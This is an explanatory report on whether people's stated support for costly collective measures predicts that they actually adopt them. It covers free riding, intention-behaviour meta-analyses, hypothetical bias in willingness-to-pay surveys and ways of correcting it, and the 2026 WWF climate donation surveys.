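# Whether stated support predicts adoption of costly collective commitments

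## What would it mean for stated support to predict adoption?

People often say they would share a cost for the common good, but then don't pay when the time comes. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes research in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% of participants said they were willing to give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but 4% gave when the researchers offered them the chance.

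Stated support is anything people or organisations say in favour of a measure, from approval in a survey to a signed pledge. Adoption means carrying out the measure as its supporters described it and bearing the burden they said they would accept. Whether stated support predicts adoption matters to anyone who has to rely on what others say, such as a government that finds a majority for a new tax or a company deciding whether to believe its competitors' promises of restraint. The answer depends a good deal on exactly what people said and on what "predict" means.

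### Free riding

A costly collective commitment requires each party to give something up, and its benefit depends on many parties keeping it. Limits on fishing or carbon emissions are examples, as would be an agreement among competing AI companies to hold back new systems until they had tested them. A resolution to exercise more is not, because a person who exercises benefits whatever others do. Much of the research that Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues review in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021) concerns private acts such as exercise, diet and contraception, so this older evidence needs some care when applied to collective commitments.

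Collective commitments differ from other commitments in that members are tempted to leave the work to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, that temptation arises when the benefit to each member of a group depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably gives up more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do.

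Street lighting is a standard example, since a lamp that lights the road for one household lights it for all. On a hypothetical dark street of 100 households, each can pay £100 towards lamps, and every £100 buys light worth £2 to each household, or £200 in all. If everyone pays, each household gets £200 worth of light for £100. But a household that keeps its money while the other 99 pay gets £198 worth of light for nothing, and one that pays alone gets only £2 worth for its £100. If *n* is the number of households, *c* the cost of one contribution and *b* its value to each household, paying changes a household's own position by *b* − *c*, here a loss of £98, however many others pay. Yet if all pay, each gains *nb* − *c*, here £100. The problem exists whenever *c* is between *b* and *nb*.

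Free riding is benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. If nobody on the street pays for a streetlight, nobody is free riding, because there is no light to benefit from, but the incentive to free ride is still the reason they have no light.

Now suppose that the council proposes to charge every household £100. Each household then chooses between a street where everyone pays and one where no one does, instead of deciding only for itself, and it comes out £100 ahead if everyone pays. So the same household can vote for the charge and give nothing to a voluntary collection, without changing its mind or lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Thomas Hobbes defended the state in the seventeenth century on much the same ground, arguing that each person does better under a power that compels everyone than under none.

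### Four kinds of statement

It is easy to run together statements that commit the speaker to quite different things.

Someone who approves of a rule for everyone, such as "the council should charge each household £100", has not committed to paying anything before the rule exists. The act that matches this approval is voting for the rule. Adoption comes later, when the rule is in force at its full cost and the people under it comply. Voting for the charge is consistent with never having given to a voluntary fund, but not with evading the charge once it applies.

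An unconditional offer to act ("I will pay £100") is a stronger statement. Someone who makes this offer adopts the commitment only by paying the whole sum, whatever their neighbours do. The people who told researchers they would give to WWF made this kind of offer, since they didn't make their donation conditional on what others gave.

An offer to pay can also depend on what others do, as in "I will pay if most of the street pays." This fits a common pattern called conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more when they expect others to contribute more. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) makes the broad claim that most people decide whether to cooperate based on what they think others will do. One motive is prudence. Another is the wish not to be a "sucker" whose contributions others free-ride on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy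 notes that this wish can keep people from contributing even when doing so would be worth the direct cost.

Someone who makes a conditional offer adopts it by acting once the condition holds. Suppose a woman says she will pay £100 if 80 of her neighbours do, and only 30 pay. She can keep her money without breaking her word, but she has not shown that she would have paid. A researcher who counts her as either a defaulter or a contributor is therefore guessing. An unmet condition is a real defence for not acting, but a speaker who wants credit for the offer without having to act on it can pick a condition that will never be met, or one so vague that nobody can tell whether it has been. An offer is easier to judge if it specifies how many others must act, which ones, by when, and who checks.

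Informal conditional offers also depend on guesses about other people. Social comparison is the habit of judging one's own conduct or position by that of others, and people may be wrong about what others are doing. The perception gap is the difference between the number of people who support or do something and the number others think support or do it. On a street where 90 households would pay if most did, all 90 may not pay because each thinks the other 89 would not.

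A conditional pledge is a more formal device, a promise that takes effect only if named others make or keep the same promise. If all 100 households sign a paper that binds them only once every one has signed, each signature decides whether the lamps go up, and signing is worth £100 to the signer. In the eighteenth century, David Hume explained why this works in small groups. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but he thought a thousand people could never manage it.

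A public pledge is a statement that a party makes openly and in its own name, so that others can hold the party to it. It may contain an unconditional or a conditional offer. Because the pledge is public, defaulting on it would damage the party's reputation. Ajzen and colleagues report considerable evidence that commitment makes people more likely to follow through. In one experiment, people who explicitly committed to returning a short questionnaire did so at a high rate. Returning a questionnaire takes little effort, though, so the result shows little about pledges that would require a company to give up a product or lead a government to lose an election.

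Adopting a public pledge means doing everything its text promised by the date it set. A party that rewrites the text before then has not adopted the original. It also matters whether the pledge names an act or a result. Ajzen and colleagues distinguish behaviour, which is largely under a person's control, from goals, which are less so. For example, someone can eat less and go to the gym and still not lose weight. Similarly, a company can run every safety test it promised and still release a product that does harm. It would then have kept a pledge to test, but not a pledge that its product would be safe.

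These distinctions can greatly change the apparent gap between stated support and adoption. Suppose that 70 of the 100 households approve of a compulsory charge, 40 of them say they would pay into a voluntary fund if most others did, 10 say they would pay regardless, and 9 do pay. Nearly all of the 10 who said they would pay regardless may have done so. Comparing the 9 who paid with the 70 who approve of a compulsory charge would make it look as if most supporters had failed to act on their intentions.

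### Level accuracy and rank accuracy

Even when people state support for the same kind of action that researchers later measure, their statements can predict that action in one sense and fail to in another. In the following invented example, researchers ask 100 people whether they will take part in a shared scheme, and later see who does.

| | Acted | Did not act | Total | Share who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
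| Said yes | 8 | 32 | 40 | 20% |
| Said no | 1 | 59 | 60 | 1.7% |
| Everyone | 9 | 91 | 100 | 9% |

Level accuracy is whether the share of people who say yes matches the share who act. It is poor here, since 40 people say yes and only 9 take part. Rank accuracy is whether people who say yes are more likely to act than people who say no. It is excellent here, since those who say yes are 12 times as likely to take part. The answers are therefore valuable to an organiser deciding whom to approach, but a scheme that needs 30 participants would still fail.

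A survey can also get the total right when individual answers predict nothing. If 16 of the 40 people who said yes had acted, and 24 of the 60 who said no, the total would have been 40, as the survey suggested. But 40% of each group would have acted, so knowing people's answers would not have helped predict which of them acted.

Much of the research on attitudes reports only correlations, which show whether people who express more support are also more likely to act. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together; in the table it is about 0.31. When the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the field in 1969, he found coefficients rarely above 0.30 and, as Ajzen and colleagues recount, came close to recommending that psychologists give up on attitudes. The table suggests that he was too pessimistic about whether attitudes predict who is more likely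 to act, because a coefficient of that size can go with a twelvefold difference in behavior. It also shows that a correlation of that size does not guarantee that as many people will act as say they will. According to the climate news outlet Drilled, academics who run climate surveys defend them partly by showing that stated willingness to pay correlates with actual donations. This is good evidence that the replies are not just noise, but it does not establish that as many people will pay as say so.

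The opposite kind of figure is just as common. The Hot or Cool Institute's *Attitude-Behavior Gap* reports that writers on ethical shopping speak of a "30:3" pattern, in which 30% of consumers intend to buy ethical goods and 3% do. These percentages give only the levels of intention and buying, not whether the 3% who buy are among the 30% who intended to.

In practice, stated support tends to overpredict adoption. Ajzen and colleagues observe that people who say they will not do something admirable seldom do it, while people who say they will may or may not. They cite a 1965 study that asked white American students whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man for various uses meant to improve race relations. Those who were unwilling later signed very few releases, and about half of those who had said they were highly willing followed through. Where this pattern holds,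 the share of people who say yes is better treated as an upper limit on adoption than as an estimate of it.

### How comparisons of words and deeds mislead

Some of the gap between what people say and what they do comes from how researchers compare the two. The most common fault is to compare an easy answer, such as ticking a box, with a demanding act, such as giving away 1% of a household's income. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) develops the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that verbal approval and demanding action are easier and harder expressions of the same attitude. The stronger the attitude, the more money, time, effort or social awkwardness a person will accept to act on it. On this view, a person with a moderate attitude who voices support but doesn't take the harder action is no more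 inconsistent than a pupil who can add but cannot integrate.

Some evidence contradicts Campbell's theory. Ajzen and colleagues describe an experiment in which students could agree to give to a scholarship fund, once hypothetically and once with real money. Those who agreed only in the hypothetical case had attitudes just as favourable as those who paid, whereas Campbell's theory implies that they should have cared less about giving. Weak conviction therefore cannot fully explain why some students agreed only hypothetically, though the experiment does not rule out an effect of cost itself. The difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real is called hypothetical bias. Researchers try to reduce it through consequentiality, which is respondents' belief that their answers may affect what happens and what they must pay. Some tell participants, for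 instance, that their answers will go to the government.

The question and the act may also concern different things. Ajzen and colleagues hold that a measure of attitude should match the behaviour in four respects: action, target, context and time. In eight studies that varied only how well they matched, attitudes towards the specific act correlated 0.54 with behaviour and general attitudes only 0.13. The correlation can also weaken with delay. In data on condom use, intention correlated 0.60 with behaviour after a month and 0.12 after a year. The choice of recipient can matter too, since a person may be willing to pay for the climate but have doubts about WWF. Kevin Tiede, who led the WWF research, told Milligan that his comparison of willingness with donations was only partly direct, and that more people might have given if they had had more time and a choice of where the money went.

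Self-reported behaviour is a weaker test than observed behaviour because people who overstate their concern to look good may overstate their deeds for the same reason. Their two sets of answers would then agree with each other without matching what they do. In studies of persuasion, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, a message can raise people's intentions without raising their activity, so ranking messages by their effect on intentions may be a poor guide to which ones work. Their own example shows that actual behaviour can be hard to measure. In a survey of almost 16,000 young people, 52% said they would join protests, and Dablander and colleagues estimated from their personal experience at protests that real attendance was at least a thousand times lower. It is plausible that attendance falls short of stated intentions, but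 their figure for the size of the gap is an impression.

Finally, the people who state support may not be the ones who must act on it. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple, and almost every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. When he later wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, almost all the replies were negative. Ajzen and colleagues report an objection that critics raised decades later, that the letters may have been answered by someone other than the staff who served the couple. The problem is worse for pledges made by organisations, because the executive who signs a pledge may have left by the time it falls due, and is often not the manager who must cut a budget or delay a deadline to meet it.

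## How well do intentions and stated willingness to pay predict what individuals do?

Psychologists and economists have spent decades comparing what individuals say with what they do. Psychologists usually ask whether people intend to do something and report how closely the answers correlate with later behaviour, which bears on rank accuracy. Economists usually ask how much people would pay and compare that sum with what they pay when the money is real, which bears on level accuracy. Both fields now have enough studies for meta-analyses, which pool results across studies.

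### Intentions and behaviour

An intention, such as "I intend to give blood next month", is a decision to act, so it commits the speaker to more than approving of blood donation does. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies that measured intentions first and behaviour later. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives the average correlation between the two as 0.53. This is well above the correlations between attitudes and behaviour that Wicker found, which seldom exceeded 0.30.

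The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. For a correlation of 0.53, that share is 28%. The other 72% reflects everything else, including changed circumstances, forgetfulness and poor measurement. Nearly the same correlation can also occur with very different numbers of people acting. Suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 intend to act. If 34 of them do, along with 2 of the other 40, the correlation is 0.53 and 36 people act. If 49 of the 60 act, along with 11 of the other 40, the correlation is almost the same, but 60 people act, as many as intended to.

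Sheeran traced most of the mismatch between intentions and behaviour to people who intended to act and didn't. This fits Ajzen and colleagues' finding that intentions overpredicted behaviour.

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) puts the average correlation between intention and behaviour lower, at 0.42 across 465 studies. The six meta-analyses behind this figure range from 0.40 for health behaviours to 0.58 for driving. Attitudes correlated only 0.30 with behaviour, so asking people what they will do predicts behaviour better than asking what they approve of. But some of the correlation between intention and behaviour comes from habit, since people who already run tend both to intend to run and to do it. When researchers controlled for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.22. For a new collective commitment, 0.22 is probably the better guide, because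 nobody has a record of keeping it yet.

Correlations can't establish that intentions cause behaviour, since something else, such as an interest in health, may cause both. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behaviour with that of an untreated group. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (*d*) and behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the untreated group on intention but only about 64% on behaviour, where 50% would mean no effect.

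Even the 0.36 may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. Conner and Norman point to 15 further experiments in which the treatments hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, so such treatments must also work in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they can act. But the experiments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects, which suggests that intentions do have some influence. That influence can be small. In 11 experiments on exercise, a change of 0.45 in intentions went with a change of only 0.15 in activity. A campaign that gets more people to say they will act should therefore produce some extra action, but much less than the change in their answers would suggest.

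### What makes an intention hold

The best sign that people will act on an intention is that they still have it when asked again. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated 0.60 with behaviour among people whose intentions were stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions fluctuated. People who feel certain, or who expect to regret not acting, also follow through more often, and this seems to be largely because they are less likely to change their minds. A single poll cannot show whose support is stable, so asking the same people again may be more useful than polling a larger sample.

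Intentions also predict behaviour better when people prioritise the goal and when it does not compete with their other goals. They predict behaviour less well when the act is difficult. This may be why they predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, who have less time and money to act on their intentions. Sheeran and Webb include other people's co-operation among the things that make a goal easy or hard, and a collective commitment depends on it more than most goals do.

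People follow through on an intention more reliably when they have decided for themselves that an act is worthwhile than when they are responding to social pressure. Sheeran and Webb also report that if someone forms an intention in order to be a certain kind of person, it can become less likely to lead to action once others have noticed it. Someone who wants to be seen as green, for instance, may feel that announcing a plan to give up flying has already achieved that. Ajzen and colleagues, however, found evidence that explicit commitment improves follow-through. These findings could both be true if commitment helps when somebody will check whether the person acted, but does harm when the person gets credit just for the announcement.

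Many people who fail to act on an intention held it sincerely. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended act after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when the researchers divided their attention. People also miss their chance to act, or have second thoughts when the time comes. Keeping track of progress helps, but few people monitor their household energy use or regularly check their bank balance. Sheeran and Webb suggest this is partly because people want to keep a good opinion of themselves.

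### Stated and actual payments

For a long time most economists thought hypothetical bias was reason enough to ignore what people said they would do. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) describes a more favourable recent view, in which answers to carefully designed questions often predict real choices but may still be systematically wrong. According to *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023), researchers who have data on both stated and actual choices tend to either calculate the correlation between the two or measure the average bias.

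Researchers usually measure hypothetical bias by dividing the amount people say they would pay by the amount they actually pay, so a ratio of 2 means people said they would pay twice what they did. In 2001 the economists John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 studies and put the ratio at about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a much lower figure, a median ratio of 1.35 across 83 comparisons from 28 studies. It included only studies that asked what people would pay, not how much they would want in return for giving something up, and that used the same method for the hypothetical and real payments.

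The mean of the same 83 ratios was 2.60. It is much higher than the median because a few ratios were very high, the highest being 25. The ten highest averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54, so those ten make up nearly half of the sum of all 83. The median, or middle value, would be the same if the highest ratio were 2,500. The arithmetic of averaging ratios also exaggerates overstatement. If one group says it would pay half of what it actually pays and another says double, their ratios are 0.5 and 2, and the mean is 1.25 even though the two errors are proportionally equal.

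The median therefore describes a typical study better than the mean, which reflects how wrong some studies are. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in the extreme cases that would help an organisation relying on a single survey tell whether its own is one of them. Each ratio compares group averages, so a median of 1.35 doesn't mean that a typical person exaggerates by 35%. A group's ratio can be 1.35 even if most members answer accurately, as long as a few promise far more than they would pay.

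Bias grew with the sum people named, which was the clearest pattern in the data. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts almost no bias for a stated payment of $10, but a ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.5 at $21.50 and 2 at $32.50. Part of this may be arithmetic, because exaggerating an answer makes it larger. If the pattern is real, though, stated willingness to pay is less reliable for large sacrifices than for small ones.

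Later syntheses with much more data find a gap of broadly similar size. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, gathered 462 observations from 87 studies and found that the ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay had a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11. Without the surveys that had tried to correct the bias, the median was 1.58 and the mean 2.52.

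There is less agreement about what causes the bias. Economists distinguish private goods, which only the buyer enjoys, from public goods such as street lighting. Atozou and colleagues found almost the same median bias for both, 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. Some of the earlier meta-analyses they compare found more bias for public goods, one found less, and one found no clear difference. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, covered 131 studies, the most of any of these analyses, but could not reproduce all the earlier findings about which survey features affect the bias.

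### Correcting the answers

Researchers have devised several ways to bring stated willingness to pay closer to real payments. In nine studies that reported results both with and without a correction, Murphy and colleagues found that corrections cut the median ratio of stated to actual payments from 2.66 to 1.18 and the mean from 5.42 to 1.59. Comparing results within the same study provides stronger evidence than comparing different studies.

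The simplest correction is a warning, which economists call cheap talk. Before asking the question, the researcher explains that people in earlier surveys said they would pay more than they did, and asks respondents to answer as if they had to pay now with their own money. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 67 studies and found that warnings lower stated values by about 20% on average. That would reduce a ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.41 to 1.13, but a ratio of 3 only to 2.4. Warnings worked better for public goods and where the real bias was larger. However, they may lower honest answers as well as exaggerated ones, so a lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. Some researchers have asked participants to sign an oath to tell the truth, with promising results in the laboratory.

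A second method is to ask people how sure they are of their answers. *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements* (Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson, 2008) describes two common versions. One offers a choice between "probably sure" and "definitely sure", and the other uses a scale from 1 to 10. The researcher then counts an uncertain yes as a no.

For example, suppose that 50 out of 100 people say they would pay £20 for a new footpath, but 20 of the 50 rate their certainty below 7 out of 10. The researcher recodes those 20 answers as no, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 30% and the expected revenue from £1,000 to £600. If 30 people in a similar group of 100 pay when asked for real money, the corrected estimate is exactly right. Counting only answers of 9 or 10 as yes might have left 15 people, making the estimate far too low. Loomis (2014), in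 *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, notes that a cut-off of 7 has matched real donations reasonably well, but that the right cut-off is hard to know without real payments to compare against. The method can also only lower an estimate, because researchers do not recode an uncertain no as a yes.

Loomis tallied how both methods had performed in studies that he considered representative.

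| Correction | Estimates | Removed the bias | Reduced it | Over-corrected | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Certainty recoding | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Atozou and colleagues also found certainty recoding more effective than warnings. Their model implies that, other things being equal, recoding cuts the ratio by nearly half and warnings cut it by about a quarter. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, concluded that recoding can remove the bias entirely or even overcorrect for it, and called for more tests with binding payments.

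Another approach is to ask respondents what they think others would pay rather than what they would pay themselves, on the theory that people exaggerate partly to look good. People take a less flattering view of others, and in two laboratory experiments that Loomis cites, their guesses came close to what respondents actually paid.

The remaining method, consequentiality, is meant to give people a reason to answer truthfully. Loomis lists three conditions that the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves proposed. Respondents must believe that their answers could affect what happens to them, the question must be a simple yes or no, and everyone must be required to pay if the measure goes ahead.

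Suppose a town asks residents whether it should build a flood barrier and charge each of them £40. Let *v* be what the barrier is worth in pounds to one resident, and *p* the amount by which her yes raises the chance that the town builds it and sends out the bills. Saying yes changes her expected position by *p*(*v* − 40), which is positive if the barrier is worth more than £40 to her and negative if it is worth less. An honest answer therefore serves her best as long as *p* is above zero, however small. If *p* is zero, her answer has no effect on whether she gets the barrier or the bill, so she may answer simply to please the interviewer.

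The incentives are different if a charity asks whether she would donate £40 towards a barrier. Her yes may encourage the charity to start a fund, but it doesn't oblige her to give anything. She stands to gain *pv*, which is positive even if the barrier is worth only £5 to her, so she has a reason to say yes. When the charity later asks for the money, she has a reason to refuse even if the barrier is worth £60 to her, because she can benefit from other people's donations. Comparing hypothetical with real donations can therefore exaggerate hypothetical bias, because people have reason to overstate what they would give and then to give less than the good is worth to them.

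In a 2018 analysis, Penn and Hu found that consequentiality reduced the bias, and Loomis describes consequential surveys whose results came close to those of real local referendums. But the effect depends on what respondents believe the consequences will be. Loomis and two colleagues found that hunters said they would pay about half of what their actual purchases of deer and elk licences implied. A likely reason is that they expected a high answer to raise the price of a licence they could already buy.

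### From individual acts to shared costs

Most of this research, like the older work on attitudes, concerns private acts or one-time payments. Conner and Norman acknowledge that psychologists have relied too heavily on health behaviour and studied environmental, political and prosocial behaviour too little. The psychological figures therefore leave out the temptation to free ride, which may well make people less likely to act on their intentions when others share the burden.

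The economic studies come closer to collective commitments, since about half of those that Atozou and colleagues collected involve public goods. But where the real payment is a donation, nobody can tell how much of the gap between stated and actual payments comes from people exaggerating how much they value the good and how much comes from free riding. The difference matters for policy because a compulsory charge would address free riding but not exaggeration.

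The sums are also small. In the data Murphy and colleagues used, the median stated payment was $7.18 and the largest was $301. If bias grows with the amount, a ratio of 1.35 is probably too optimistic for a permanent tax or a promise to give up a percentage of income. People who pay only once also have no chance to stop contributing after seeing others stop.

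## How many people who say they would contribute to a shared good actually contribute?

The WWF survey comes closer to a costly collective commitment than most research on intentions and payments. People benefit from a stable climate whether or not they pay for it, so they are strongly tempted to free ride, and giving up 1% of household income is a bigger sacrifice than the few dollars at stake in most payment experiments. The survey was one of five that Kevin Tiede and his colleagues Maur and Betsch ran in Germany and the United States in 2024 and 2025 and published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2026. According to their preprint, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, 5,081 people took part, and the team preregistered all five surveys, recording their plans before collecting the data.

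### Money, a lawsuit and an online task

In the WWF survey, 37% of participants said they would give, but only 4% did. At most 11% of those who said they would give therefore did so, and fewer if some of the donors had first said no. About nine times as many people said they would give as gave, whereas in studies of hypothetical bias people typically say they would pay about 1.4 times what they do pay. Forgetting probably explains none of this gap, because the offer came in the same survey as the question.

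Level accuracy was thus very poor, but the two percentages don't show rank accuracy, meaning whether people who said they were willing were more likely to give. If all the donors came from the willing group, 11% of that group gave. If donors were equally common in both groups, 4% of each gave and the answers did not predict who would give. Drilled reports correlations between stated willingness and real donations that make the first possibility more likely, though they come from other surveys.

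The share of people who say they would contribute depends heavily on the survey. Nearly 70% of people across 125 countries said they would give 1% of household income to stop climate change, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (2024). Part of the difference from 37% may be that some people would pay to protect the climate but not through WWF. Answers to the same question can also vary between samples. *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain* (Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, 2026) compared German politicians' guesses about how many people would give 1% of their income with the results of two surveys. The average guess was about 29 percentage points below the share in an online sample of about 1,000 Germans, but about 56 points below the share among 1,000 Germans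 whom Gallup had interviewed by telephone in 2021 and 2022, so willingness must have been about 27 points higher in the telephone sample. People may find it harder to say no to an interviewer than on a web page, and opinion may have shifted between the two surveys. Whatever the reason, the gap between stated willingness and the 4% who donated would be much larger if measured against the telephone sample.

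In another of Tiede's surveys, on political action, participants read a constitutional complaint that Greenpeace was leading against the German government to demand stricter climate policies. They said whether they would join it as claimants, donate to the case or both, and then had the chance to do so. Here too, few people acted. Joining the complaint does not cost 1% of a household's income, so money is probably not the only obstacle, although people may have other reasons to avoid joining a lawsuit.

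In a third survey, the more pages of an online task participants completed, the more money went to WWF. Contributing took time and effort, which the researchers could measure directly. Participants also rated their own habits and their support for eight climate policies. The survey was mainly meant to compare these measures with participants' beliefs about other people, so it is less relevant to whether stated support predicts action.

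### What participants believed about one another

On average, people in the WWF survey guessed that 34% of the others would say yes and that 23% would give. The first guess was nearly right, but the second was almost six times the actual share. Participants evidently expected about two-thirds of those who said yes to pay, but at most a ninth did. People who judge by intuition how much to trust a poll are likely to make the same mistake.

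Tiede and his colleagues think these errors come from the way people estimate proportions of any kind. Somebody who has only a vague idea of how common a behaviour is will sensibly avoid extreme answers, and so will guess too high for rare behaviours and too low for common ones. One simple way to write this is

guess = *w* × truth + (1 − *w*) × *m*,

where *m* is a middling value that a person would guess with no information, and *w* is the weight they give to what they know. The figures from the WWF survey fit if *w* is one-third and *m* is about 32.5%. Two guesses can't test a formula with two unknowns, but the survey with the online task covered many more policies and habits, and Milligan reports that it showed the same pattern. Participants underestimated support for popular policies and overestimated it for unpopular, restrictive ones. They also underestimated how many people had common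 climate-friendly habits and overestimated how many had rarer ones.

If people simply pull their estimates towards the middle, they underestimate other people's support but overestimate what other people do. Correcting both errors would give them reason for optimism about support but pessimism about action. This complicates the assumption of many climate researchers that people hold back because they think they are in a minority, and would do more if told the truth. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group hold a view but believe that most of the others do not. General caution about numbers doesn't fully explain the estimates, however, since people who were active on climate change, or talked and read about it more, gave higher estimates throughout.

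### Telling people what others say and do

Tiede and his colleagues tested whether correcting these beliefs changes behaviour. In each of two further experiments, they divided participants into three groups. One group read that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their household income, another read that 4% had actually given it, and a control group received no information. Everyone then said how willing they were to support WWF and had the chance to donate.

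People who read the 68% figure said they were more willing to donate than the control group did, but the figure had no obvious effect on donations. If anything, telling people about widespread support widened the gap between what they said and what they gave. Learning that only 4% had given did not make people more willing to donate, sign petitions or discuss climate change. It had no obvious effect on donations either, but so few people donated that a decrease would have been hard to detect.

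Published accounts differ slightly on how correcting people's beliefs affected their willingness to donate. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* (2026) reports no increase, while the preprint's summary says corrections "partly affected" what people said about donating. All the accounts report that donations did not change.

The experiments are better evidence against a large effect on donations than against a small one. If the five surveys were of similar size, each of the three groups in each experiment had about 340 people, and at a rate of 4%, about 14 of them would give. Chance could easily produce a difference of two percentage points between groups of that size, so the researchers would probably have missed a rise from 4% to 5%. That rise would give a charity a quarter more donors, which would be well worth the price of a message, but it would narrow a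 gap of 33 points by only one point.

Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the study, told Milligan that a single message may be too weak. People may need to hear it repeatedly, or to experience for themselves that support is widespread. She also suggested that visible acts such as protesting or being vegetarian might influence others more than private donations do. Her point limits what the experiments show about social influence in general, and it suggests that campaigners may need to do more than publish a poll.

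Others doubt whether the WWF survey makes a fair comparison. Tiede thinks that more time and a choice of recipient might have produced more donations. Mauro Bertolotti, a social psychologist at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Italy, told Milligan that the gap was "a rather common finding" but that he was sceptical of such simplified measures. He said people bring assumptions and expectations to an experiment that they do not have in ordinary life, and may not decide there as they would when choosing to support a cause. A participant might also want to consult a partner before giving away part of the household's income. These objections are reasons not to treat 4% as the share of people who would ever pay, but they don't make 37% a more reliable forecast.

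### Does cost explain the gap?

Tiede and his colleagues recommend making climate-friendly behaviour easier, for instance through convenience and subsidies. That advice fits the low-cost hypothesis, which holds that people act on their attitudes when doing so demands little of them, in effort as well as money, and stop as the demands increase. *Psychological barriers moderate the attitude-behavior gap for climate change* explains the reasoning behind the hypothesis. People who care about the environment feel uncomfortable when their behaviour doesn't match their attitudes, but they also want to avoid large personal sacrifices. Easy, inexpensive actions relieve the discomfort. Even recycling demands a lot of someone who has to drive to the nearest bin.

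Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019), in *Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations*, tested the hypothesis online with real money. According to Linnaeus University's *New research indicates that our consideration for the climate comes with a price tag*, American participants received a sum that they could keep or invest in preventing carbon emissions, at a substantial risk of losing whatever they invested. In general, they invested when the stakes were low and not when they were high. The main finding was that environmental attitudes affected behaviour only when contributing was cheap, so at high cost, knowing who cared more did not help predict who would pay. In an earlier version of the paper, Farjam and colleagues wrote more cautiously that higher costs "generally reduced" the effect of attitudes.

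Campbell's theory, by contrast, treats approval and action as easier and harder expressions of one attitude. A higher cost should reduce the number of people who act, but those with the strongest attitudes should still be the most likely to do so. Cost should therefore reduce level accuracy but not rank accuracy. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* cites a supporting test by Kaiser and Schultz. In pooled data on 3,338 people, environmental attitude correlated 0.54 with behaviour, and the relationship did not depend on how costly the behaviour was. But Kaiser and Schultz limited this claim to behaviours that 5% to 95% of people engaged in. Giving 1% of one's income to WWF, at 4%, would fall just outside that range.

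Some of the disagreement may arise because correlations tend to be weaker when few people act. Suppose 37 of 100 people say they will give. If those 37 give and nobody else does, the correlation between saying yes and giving is 1. If only 4 of the 37 give, and nobody else does, the correlation is 0.27, the highest possible with 4 donors. Every donor had still said yes, but the correlation has fallen by almost three-quarters just because fewer people gave. A weaker correlation when giving costs more therefore does not by itself show that attitudes have stopped mattering. It would be better to compare how often supporters and non-supporters give at each price.

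### Distant and uncertain benefits

People hold back for reasons besides money. Hoffmann, Kanitsar and Seifert (2024), in *Behavioral barriers impede pro-environmental decision-making*, studied contributions whose benefits go to other people, are uncertain, or depend only slightly on what one person does. They recruited 800 people from the United Kingdom and the United States for an online game, and 658 of them returned two months later for a donation experiment.

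In the game, each player began with 40 tokens, worth £5 in all, and belonged to a group of three or six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put up to 4 tokens into a shared climate account. If the account reached a threshold by the end, everyone kept their remaining tokens. If it fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing them. An average of 2 tokens per player per round was enough to reach the threshold. A player who contributed that share in a successful group left with £2.50. One who contributed nothing left with £5 if the others made up the difference, but with only 50p on average if the group fell short.

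Before playing, participants said how much they thought people ought to contribute in each round. On average, they then contributed 0.09 tokens less than this, or about a penny. The gap was probably so small partly because players stood to lose their own money if the group failed. On the street without lamps, by contrast, a household's contribution always costs it more than it gains in return.

In the donation experiment, participants read descriptions of 12 forest projects and decided how much of £1 to put towards each. Every 10p raised the project's chance of receiving £1 by ten percentage points. One project was drawn at random, and only the decision about that project took effect. On average, participants put in 18p less than they had said one should. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that the designs differ too much to compare the sizes of the two gaps.

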